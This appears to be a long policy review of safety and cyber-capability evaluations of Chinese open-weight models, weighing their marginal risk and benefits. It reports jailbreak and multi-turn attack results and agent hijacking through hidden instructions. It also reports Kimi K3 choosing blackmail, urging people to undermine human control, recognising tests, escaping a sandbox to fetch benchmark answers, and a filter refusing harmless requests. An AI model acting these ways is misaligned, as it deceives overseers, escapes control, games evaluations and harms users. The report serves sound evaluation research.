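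The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. This is plausible, since a model trained on another model's answers will learn least about subjects the other model refuses to answer questions about. But the evaluators did not examine how Moonshot trained K3, and the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put less work into hacking skills than into programming.

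Moonshot doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the assessment.

### What governments have not tested

UK AISI planned to test K3 more fully once it could download the weights, but it doesn't appear to have published the results. In early December 2026, the publication list of CAISI, which NIST has since renamed CAISSI, included nothing on K3.1 Pro, V4.1-Flash or Qwen3.8. Official evidence therefore lags well behind the models that people can now download. Moonshot's own test showed a large jump in hacking skill from K3 to K3.1 Pro, so the July finding that Moonshot trailed far behind may no longer hold.

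Government evaluators have given Alibaba the least attention, even though its models are the most downloaded. The only Qwen result in these evaluations is a score for an 80-billion-parameter model's political answers. Governments may prefer to test whichever open model looks strongest at cyberattacks, and Alibaba kept its most capable models closed until August.

Recent government evaluations have focused mainly on Zhipu. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but a third government has also tested the model. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to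 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

American politicians have applied the finding to Chinese developers in general. In a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited it as evidence that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the research group Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. A result for GLM-5.3 can't replace tests of Qwen3.8 or K3.1 Pro, which different companies trained on different data.

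Most of these evaluations measure how well a model performs by itself. Decisions about publishing weights would benefit more from measuring what evaluators call uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. NIST has drafted guidance on measuring uplift and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027.

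## What did security firms and independent researchers find?

Private testers published results on Chinese open-weight models months before any government did. Most of these testers report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests a model complies with. The best-known result is a rate of 100 percent for DeepSeek's R1. Other studies found rates close to zero for DeepSeek and Kimi models, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers ran their tests.

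### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

Within two weeks of R1's release in January 2025, researchers from Cisco, an American maker of network equipment and security software, tested it with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from the HarmBench safety test and ran a program that searched for a working jailbreak for each one and found one all 50 times. People checked the jailbreaks, and the test cost less than $50.

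The team ran the same test on other developers' models. The table gives the scores that Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* and Futurism reported.

| Model | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 50 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | 96% | 48 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 18 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 26% | 13 |

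R1 did far worse than the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but its result differed from that of Llama 3.1, another open-weight model, by only two requests. Commenters on Cisco's post noted that GPT-4o hadn't done much better than R1 either, and one gave ChatGPT's score as 86 percent.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. The test can't show whether they did, and Llama 3.1 scored nearly as badly although Meta had not trained it to reason as R1 does. Cisco also concluded that companies should use third-party guardrails, which Cisco sells. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*).

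DeepSeek's own tests of R1 without its filter, and CAISI's tests of an updated version, later supported the main finding.

### Longer conversations

In November 2025 Cisco published *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of eight open-weight models. The researchers sent each model 1,024 separate prompts. They also had another AI model try to steer each one towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation. A third model judged the results.

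| Model | Success with one prompt | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Qwen3-32B looks safer than Google's Gemma in the first column, but over several turns it gave way more than three times as often as Gemma. The developer's country explains little. The French and American models at the top of the table did worse than both Qwen and DeepSeek, while the model from China's Zhipu did better than Microsoft's.

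Chang and colleagues blamed the developers' priorities, noting that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety in the technical reports for these models, while Google and OpenAI did. Their guess is reasonable, but a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests without writing about it.

Cisco ran the tests with its own commercial product and said the findings were meant partly to show the value of professional security services. It also warned that anyone repeating the tests might get different results.

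Closed models have the same weakness. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) repeated the exercise on 15 models from American companies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 2.2 to 64.9 percent of the time with single prompts and 7.9 to 88.3 percent over several turns, depending on the model. The most easily steered closed model was therefore about as weak as Qwen3-32B, but the best resisted far better than any of the eight open models.

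### Political words and insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a danger to honest users, whereas jailbreak tests measure what a model will do for someone with bad intentions. CrowdStrike tested R1 on 50 programming tasks, changing only the system prompt. Some versions of the prompt added details irrelevant to the tasks, such as that the code was for a bank or for a customer in Taiwan.

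CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the system prompt and collected five answers to each task, for a total of 30,250 answers per model. It ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the results.

CrowdStrike found security flaws in 19 percent of R1's programs when no customer or place was mentioned, and in 27.2 percent when the code was described in the system prompt as being for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent, or about eight more flawed programs in every hundred.

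There are several reasons for caution:

- **Small groups.** Each version of the system prompt produced only 250 answers, so 27.2 percent means 68 flawed programs.
- **Many comparisons.** With 120 altered prompts, about six would pass the usual 5 percent test of statistical significance by luck. But luck would not be expected to favour Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, which are the examples CrowdStrike gives.
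- **Two changes at once.** The baseline prompt mentioned neither Tibet nor a control system, and CrowdStrike did not report the rate for a control system elsewhere.
- **An automated judge.** An AI model rated the code. It was right about 91 percent of the time on 85 answers that a person also rated. Errors spread evenly across the prompts would hide a difference rather than create one.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write bad code on purpose. It suggested that training the model to follow Communist Party values had taught it to associate certain groups with negative things, and that this made its code for them worse. Another possibility is that any alarming context makes R1 write worse code. CrowdStrike included Islamic State among its additions to the prompts but did not publish that result, which could help to distinguish between the two explanations.

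The evidence on refusals is clearer. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while the Western models almost never refused. In some of these cases, R1 planned a full answer in its reasoning but then refused to give it. Because CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, the refusals must come from the model itself.

Nobody else appears to have repeated the code experiment. CAISI found that DeepSeek's downloaded weights still have a political slant, which makes the result more believable, but CAISI measured answers to political questions, not code quality.

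### Newer DeepSeek and Kimi models

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, found that V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism but complied with 98 to 100 percent of them under adversarial testing. Concordia AI's tests of the August version had a similar result.

Concordia AI also reported that the August version was substantially safer than the April one. It was less willing to try to persuade people on harmful topics, though still more willing than the other models in the comparison, and its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot. With filters, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

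*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, gives the fullest description of a 2026 test. The report covers the university's own family of open models, which compete with the Chinese models and are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The university's researchers ran their own largest model alongside Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as agents in sealed test environments, with the same tools and permissions. The table shows how often each model gave usable help towards a harmful goal, and how often it completed harmless tasks.

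| Type of task | Number | Kimi K3 | V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | 194 | 25.3% | 34.5% | 22.7% | 34.0% |
| Hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 40 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 62.5% |
| Harm built up over several turns | 20 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| All harmful tasks | 254 | 34.6% | 41.3% | 28.4% | 41.7% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 57 | 89.5% | 86.0% | 77.2% | 86.0% |

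The university had an interest in making its own model look good, but that model came last on harmful tasks, which is a reason to trust the comparison. K3 did better than V4-Flash overall and was the most useful on harmless tasks. In the rows with 40 and 20 tasks, hidden instructions and gradual escalation appeared to work much better than asking outright, but those rows are too small to separate models that are a few points apart.

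The agent test included no closed models, so it can't show whether K3 is less safe than its American competitors. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in December that open-weight models fared worst in a new comparison of AI agents.

Concordia AI also monitors leading models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. These trends are industry-wide and not specific to the three companies.

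Independent tests of Alibaba's newest models are harder to find. SK Telecom's small comparison, which included Qwen3.5, is one of the few.

### Results that favour the models

An older Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, did well on a safety benchmark from Stanford University. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists its average score as 0.79 out of 1, above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.74) and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (0.71) but below Claude 4.5 Sonnet (0.90) and GPT-5 (0.93). DeepSeek's R1 scored only 0.48, so the gap between the two Chinese open-weight models was larger than the gap between Qwen3-235B and GPT-5, the best American model.

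Ubicloud, a cloud company, gave Kimi K2.6 an overall score of 93.77 out of 100 on a set of publicly available safety tests, just below Claude Opus 4.8 at 94.95. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 78.90, mainly because it did badly on hostile instructions hidden in other material. Some of the tests were small, such as the one on protecting personal data, which used 25 prompts.

Ubicloud warned that a buyer who relied only on such benchmarks would conclude that the leading open models were about as safe as the closed one. That might be a mistake. K2.6 scored 99.81 on hidden instructions in Ubicloud's figures, but CAISI, which developed new attacks for each model it tested, found that K2.6 was probably easier to hijack than GLM-5.2.

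### Two rates for Kimi K3

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 in two set-ups and got very different results. One test, run 100 times in each set-up, gave the model a part in a fictional story where it had a chance to blackmail someone.

| | Moonshot's service | Published weights on another host |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | On | Off |
| Provider's filter | On | None |
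| Chose blackmail | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the judge |
| Score on a test of honesty | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

So one researcher could report that K3 almost never resorts to blackmail, and another that it does so about a quarter of the time. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since 4 cases in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 10 percent.

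Agarwal changed both the reasoning and the filter, so the audit can't show which mattered more. A researcher could find out by testing the two missing combinations, reasoning without a filter and a filter without reasoning.

The filter made K3 look both safe and overcautious. In one test, Moonshot's service appeared to refuse 70 percent of harmless requests, compared with 4 percent for the weights alone. Agarwal traced the difference to the filter, which had returned blank answers.

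K3 also tended to detect that it was being tested, as V4-Pro had in Concordia AI's tests. All 100 of the K3 transcripts that Agarwal read included a statement that the model was being tested, and some identified the type of experiment.

Agarwal did the audit alone, and the refusal rates in its appendix don't match those in the main text, so the size of the gap matters more than the exact figures. Agarwal asked Moonshot to respond but had received no reply when the audit came out. Concordia AI found the same pattern when it tested V4-Pro with and without filters.

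### Why else do scores differ?

In Agarwal's audit, V4-Pro scored 0.032 on StrongREJECT, a fixed set of 313 harmful prompts, compared with 0.048 for K3, 0.053 for GPT-4o and 0.203 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lower scores are safer. Yet three months earlier, FAR.AI had got V4-Pro to comply almost every time. DeepSeek had not updated the model in between, so the difference probably lies in the testing. Agarwal used prompts written in advance, while FAR.AI set out to defeat the safeguards. The K2-Horizon researchers warn that fixed prompts give optimistic scores because a real attacker can react to what the model says.

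Cisco's test of R1 counted a request as a success if the program found any jailbreak that worked, while its later study counted each prompt separately. If a model gives way to 18 percent of attempts, about DeepSeek V3.1's rate for single prompts, and every attempt has the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.82^10, or about 86 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse some requests however often it gets them, but the rates per attempt and per request can still differ widely for the same model.

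Few researchers can read tens of thousands of answers, so most use software to decide which ones are harmful. The simplest kind, described in *Style Over Substance* (2026), looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and marks any answer without one as unsafe. It would pass an answer that apologised and then gave harmful instructions, and fail a harmless answer that never apologised. AI judges can consider the content, but *Style Over Substance* found that changing only an answer's presentation can reverse their verdicts too. AI judges can also miss relevant statements. Of the 100 transcripts in which Agarwal saw K3 write that it was being tested, one AI judge identified 93 and another only 73.

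CAISI and the K2-Horizon researchers defined failure differently. A vague answer to a question about explosives could be a failure in CAISI's count of responses but a pass for the K2-Horizon researchers, who counted only answers with usable help as failures.

**Language and local knowledge.** K3 and V4-Flash each refused 96 percent of harmful requests about people and institutions in the United Arab Emirates, while the university's own model refused 99.5 percent. The researchers thought K3 and V4-Flash failed to recognise some harmful requests because they lacked local knowledge. Language can make a bigger difference, as it did when CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking political questions in Chinese and in English.

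A business normally writes its own system prompt, and CrowdStrike's results suggest that even an irrelevant detail in that prompt can change how R1 behaves. A score from a test with no system prompt may therefore not apply to the product a customer uses.

### Grades for companies

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded developers rather than individual models. It gave Alibaba Cloud a D− and DeepSeek an F, and did not grade Moonshot. xAI and Mistral also got an F, and no company got a higher grade than Anthropic's C+.

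Seven outside reviewers chose the grades, mostly from what the companies had published, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, so they would get little credit for any private testing. The institute also campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and its choice of what to grade reflects that. On current harms, the category closest to the tests above, Alibaba got a C−, better than Meta's D−. The index came out four months before Concordia's assessment of V4-Pro, so DeepSeek's F doesn't reflect it.

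## How much risk do these releases add?

Jailbreak scores alone can't show a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating it. The 25 researchers who wrote the paper were mostly from universities and non-profits, but some worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

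### The six steps

The table lists each step and the answer Kapoor and colleagues gave in 2024 for one example, attackers who use AI to search for software flaws.

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm is possible without open models | Attackers already had automated tools, many of them free |
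| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Layered security, defenders' own searches, rewards for reporting flaws |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | What open models change | No known case of attackers succeeding this way |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new or better defences can offset the added risk | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them |

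They concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case, but reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already caused clear harm and few defences worked. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. The incomplete studies weren't necessarily wrong, but they didn't show that open models had added risk.

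The 2024 findings have become outdated faster than the method used to reach them. Besides testing whether a model can find a flaw, evaluators now test whether it can take over a whole network by itself. UK AISI now also estimates how many months open models take to match closed ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss study tested what a model could do after someone had fine-tuned it for harm.

Developers have also begun to use marginal risk to decide on releases, as DeepSeek does in its December policy. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that their method isn't enough for that decision, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or consider the downsides of keeping a model private. It also covers only known kinds of deliberate misuse. Constantin reported that K3 escaped from a sealed test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online. Nobody had told it to do harm, so a method based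 on misuse wouldn't have covered this.

### Kimi K3 and cyberattacks

The evidence on K3 best fits the threat of a criminal group that already has a way into a small company's network, such as a stolen password, and wants to take over the rest. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 did this by itself in one of ten attempts in a simulation. If that were its true success rate, a group that used K3 once on each of ten similar networks would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of taking over at least one.

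The attacks would also be cheap. Each attempt in the test could use up to 100 million tokens. If nearly all of these were input, ten attempts would cost about $3,000 at K3's launch price, and less with a discount for repeated text.

Much of this risk existed before K3. Four closed models that anyone could pay to use had already completed the same simulated attack, and GLM-5.2, which was free to download, had completed part of it.

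There is less evidence on existing defences. Large companies have security teams, while a small firm may have little more than automatic updates. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test can't show how often even modest precautions would stop K3.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 substantially more reliable over long attacks than earlier open models. GLM-5.2 had failed every challenge in one of Irregular's test suites, often stalling after the early stages. K3 did better on that suite but had no confirmed successes on a harder set. These results show greater ability, but no published study appears to measure how many more attacks people carried out because of K3, or how much better they did with it than with the tools they already had.

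The added risk also depends on what the release is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues suggest comparing open weights with access through the developer's service, without assuming that the service is safe. Before K3's weights were public, its safeguards didn't stop the evaluators' attacks, so a criminal could probably have got similar help from Moonshot's service. But Moonshot could later have added a filter to the service or closed the criminal's account, and it can't do either for a downloaded copy.

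Defenders can use open models too. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. There is some evidence for this. According to The Decoder, OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off. But Hugging Face employs AI engineers, while a small firm with an unpatched server gains nothing from K3 unless somebody uses the model to find the flaw and then fixes it.

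K3 probably increased the danger to small, badly defended organisations, but the size of the increase is unknown. CAISI based its overall rating of K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the rating is less certain than those of the other models. The evaluators also tested K3 before anyone could fine-tune it for attacks.

### Why is biological misuse harder to assess?

Evaluators can test a cyberattack safely on computers they own, and the attack either works or fails. But they can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they test parts of the work, such as spotting an error in a laboratory procedure. They then have to judge how much a model that can do those parts would help someone make the pathogen.

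Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models did not give people significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, because someone with perfect instructions would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. But both studies date from 2024 or earlier and used much weaker models than those of 2026.

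Concordia AI's assessment of V4-Pro is the fullest recent evidence on a model from the three companies. It found that the model might help people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Such help matters more than textbook facts because it could partly replace experience. But Concordia did not measure whether people with V4-Pro completed more laboratory work than people without it.

The other evidence has larger gaps. CAISI didn't check whether GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biology questions were correct, and UK AISI warned that its cyber results for open models can't support conclusions about other abilities. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biological misuse and published the results, but nobody appears to have done the same with a DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi model.

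Biological attacks are also too rare for the record of past attacks to show a change in the risk. Suppose the chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1 in 10,000 each year, and a release doubles it. The release would add 100 expected deaths a year (0.0001 × 1,000,000), yet decades could pass without an attack. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the starting risk or the increase for real models. An analyst who assumes practical skill is the main barrier can put the increase near zero, while one who thinks AI can teach that skill may put it much higher.

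*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes assumptions of this kind explicit. It gives nine predictions about how the first major biological, chemical or cyber attack aided by AI may happen, and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute. The predictions are specific enough to be proven wrong, but testing them would require an actual attack.

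### Do safeguards matter if anyone can remove them?

Defenders of Chinese open models sometimes respond to poor jailbreak results by saying that safeguards in open weights achieve little, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards through training. This is largely true for skilled attackers. UK AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse, and CAISI notes that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards even if it resists jailbreaks well. A group that can run K3 on its own servers can probably find someone to fine-tune it.

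Removing dangerous material from the training data might work better against such a group, since the model would lack some of the skill as well as the willingness to use it. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the model's hacking ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in the final stage of training. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks, and the model still solved most of the problems in the company's test. For each problem, it got the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Programming skill seems to supply much of what an attacker needs. Moonshot does not appear to have tested how much extra training would restore the hacking ability the model lost.

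The argument is weaker for casual users. A teenager or an amateur fraudster may give up after a refusal, or may not know that an altered version exists. But once a skilled person publishes such a version, anyone can use it without understanding how it was made. Kapoor and colleagues noted the same problem with image models, which non-experts could use after others had fine-tuned them. An altered version of a small Qwen model can run on a laptop, while an altered K3 needs an expensive server or a host willing to offer it. Refusals in the largest models therefore probably deter casual users for longer.

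People who use a hosted copy can't change the weights, so their only obstacles are the refusals the developer trained into the model and any filters the host has added. A host that adds no filter, like the one in Agarwal's audit of K3, passes on the developer's defaults, good or bad, to every customer. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that developers state which safety measures they have taken and which they leave to the companies that deploy their models.

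Agent hijacking is the clearest exception, because the victim is the person using the model, who has no reason to weaken its resistance to hostile instructions. An attacker can plant such an instruction anywhere a user's agent will read it, without needing K3's weights. Open weights let that user train the model to be more resistant, but most businesses will use it without further training. The same is true of insecure code and politically slanted answers, which also affect honest users.

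DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot therefore can't excuse weak safeguards by arguing that attackers would remove strong ones. Better safeguards would do little to stop a determined criminal but would protect many of the people the companies say openness is meant to help.

### Does a model behind the frontier add much?

Another defence is that the Chinese models trail the best closed ones, so anyone looking for the most capable assistant would go elsewhere. K3 was widely seen as behind when it came out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the overall gap at four months or more, with six as his best guess. Moonshot made the same argument for K3.1 Pro, saying it still trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months.

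However, an attacker cares about what a model will do in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI can watch for misuse, ban accounts, improve filters or withdraw a model. UK AISI points out that developers permanently lose all these options when they publish weights. A slightly weaker model that nobody can monitor may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one whose developer can detect suspicious requests.

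Closed models also carry some risk. Kapoor and colleagues observed that security engineers routinely search for software flaws, so the owner of a closed model may struggle to tell an attacker from a defender. If monitoring catches only some attackers, releasing an open model adds less risk than it would if monitoring were perfect. Even so, the comparison should not treat the closed model as freely available to everyone.

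The gap, which UK AISI put at four to seven months for cyberattacks, also gives defenders time to find and repair flaws. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly organisations install the repairs. The minimum in Moonshot's argument, three months, is below UK AISI's range.

A developer can also point out that someone else will soon publish an equally capable model. For example, Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Zhipu said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). CAISI later called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. If Zhipu would have released it even if Moonshot had kept K3 closed, K3 was the most dangerous open model for only about a month, and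 most of its marginal risk falls within that month.

This reasoning is sound for one release but misleading for a series. If every developer can say that a rival was about to publish something similar, then by this logic none of them is responsible for the total risk. One release may also speed up the next, as when Moonshot built K2 on DeepSeek's design.

Each release also raises the baseline for judging the next. Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that scores no more than 5 percent above the best open one. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the best open model would score about 63 percent above the starting point (1.05^10), even though every release followed the rule. A developer could avoid this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of a year earlier, or by naming an ability it will not release.

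Moonshot's stated limit may be looser than this imaginary rule. The company said in its announcement that it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, so a new Kimi model could be far more dangerous than any existing open-weight model and still meet this standard, as long as an American company had a more capable closed model. Maier notes that outsiders can't check the comparison because Moonshot made it with its own private test.

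### What are the benefits worth?

UK AISI, which studies AI risks, acknowledges that open models have benefits, including privacy, the freedom to adapt them and lower costs.

In UK AISI's tests of hacking skills, tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated 28 cents with V4-Pro, about 45 times less. Most of that gap comes from DeepSeek's prices, which don't depend on open weights, though competition between hosts can help keep prices low. Attackers can make the same saving.

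Local control of data is a stronger benefit because it does require weights, but buyers still have to trust a model whose training they can't inspect. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American that such models might "phone home" with users' data. Weights can't send data by themselves, so a model on a server with no internet connection shouldn't be able to do this, but an agent with access to email and the web needs closer supervision.

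According to Kapoor and colleagues, open weights let outside researchers repeat an experiment years later, when a closed model may no longer be available, and study a model without its owner's filters.

Open weights also give more people a say in how models behave, since governments and companies can retrain a model that refuses to discuss their concerns. They do less to spread control of computing power. Kapoor and colleagues thought open models were unlikely to reduce a few companies' dominance of the AI chip market, and a model of K3's size gives more power to firms with data centres than to individuals.

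Nobody has added up these benefits for any of the three companies' models. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that the economic gains from open models were largely undocumented, and asked competition regulators to measure them. A fair comparison would count marginal benefits as well as marginal risks. If K3 added little risk because GLM-5.2 was already available, then it also added little benefit for many users, since they could have run GLM-5.2 privately and adapted it. The same goes for the month before GLM-5.3. A developer who counts all the benefits of openness but only the marginal risk of one model will nearly always favour release.

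The benefits and harms also fall on different people. A bank can choose to use V4-Pro to save money, but the victim of an attack has no part in that choice. Some benefits can also wait, because if a developer held back a new flagship for six months, a hospital would lose something but could keep using the previous one. Other organisations would have six more months to repair their systems.

### The case for and against openness

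Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made the best-known attack on open models in response to K3. He argued that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". He also called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI development.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, explained the economic reasoning in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026). Strong free models force closed developers to accept lower profits, which leaves them less money to spend on their next models and lowers investors' expectations. Lambert thinks Ball is right about this effect but objects to the comparison with communism. He also says that Ball personally supports open models.

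Ball's argument deserves an answer even though his employer would gain from weaker competition. If open models reduce spending on research, people may wait longer for useful advances, including in medicine. But that concern is about who will pay for future AI, not whether K3 helps criminals. People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI might even welcome a slower pace. UK AISI raises a stronger objection to openness, which is that a developer can't undo a release, so one serious mistake about a model's abilities would be permanent.

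Lambert makes perhaps the best case for the other side. He thinks open models will spread AI through the economy by letting almost any business build its own specialised agents, and will stop a few companies from controlling the technology. He sees the slower pace as a benefit because it gives society more time to deal with new abilities and lets more people influence the outcome. He also thinks any single company is likely to have trouble controlling such an important technology safely.

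He also argues that restrictions could make defenders worse off. If the United States banned Chinese open models, American security teams would be left with closed models that limit hacking tasks, while attackers abroad would keep using the open ones. He thinks a ban would only delay the spread of dangerous abilities and might persuade people that they no longer needed to prepare. But a delay has value if defenders use it, as UK AISI assumes in its estimate of preparation time. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but thinks governments can still reduce the risk if they apply controls at the right points.

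Lambert is less convincing on what the Chinese government believes. Xi Jinping endorsed open source in the week of K3's launch, and Lambert inferred that Chinese officials did not see meaningful risk in current models. Graham Webster replied in Tech Policy Press that Xi had called for security and control in the same speech. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software, which suggests that officials do see a risk.

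Lambert saw less present danger than most. He wrote that even publishing the weights of Anthropic's Mythos, then one of the best models at hacking, would do relatively minor harm. He acknowledged that there was little public evidence and that he trusted many people at Anthropic who might disagree. He also expects the risks to grow, and thinks it would be seriously dangerous to publish the weights of a model that was alone at the frontier. He wants the best closed models to stay several months ahead as a buffer. He estimated that K3 had just cut their lead from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.
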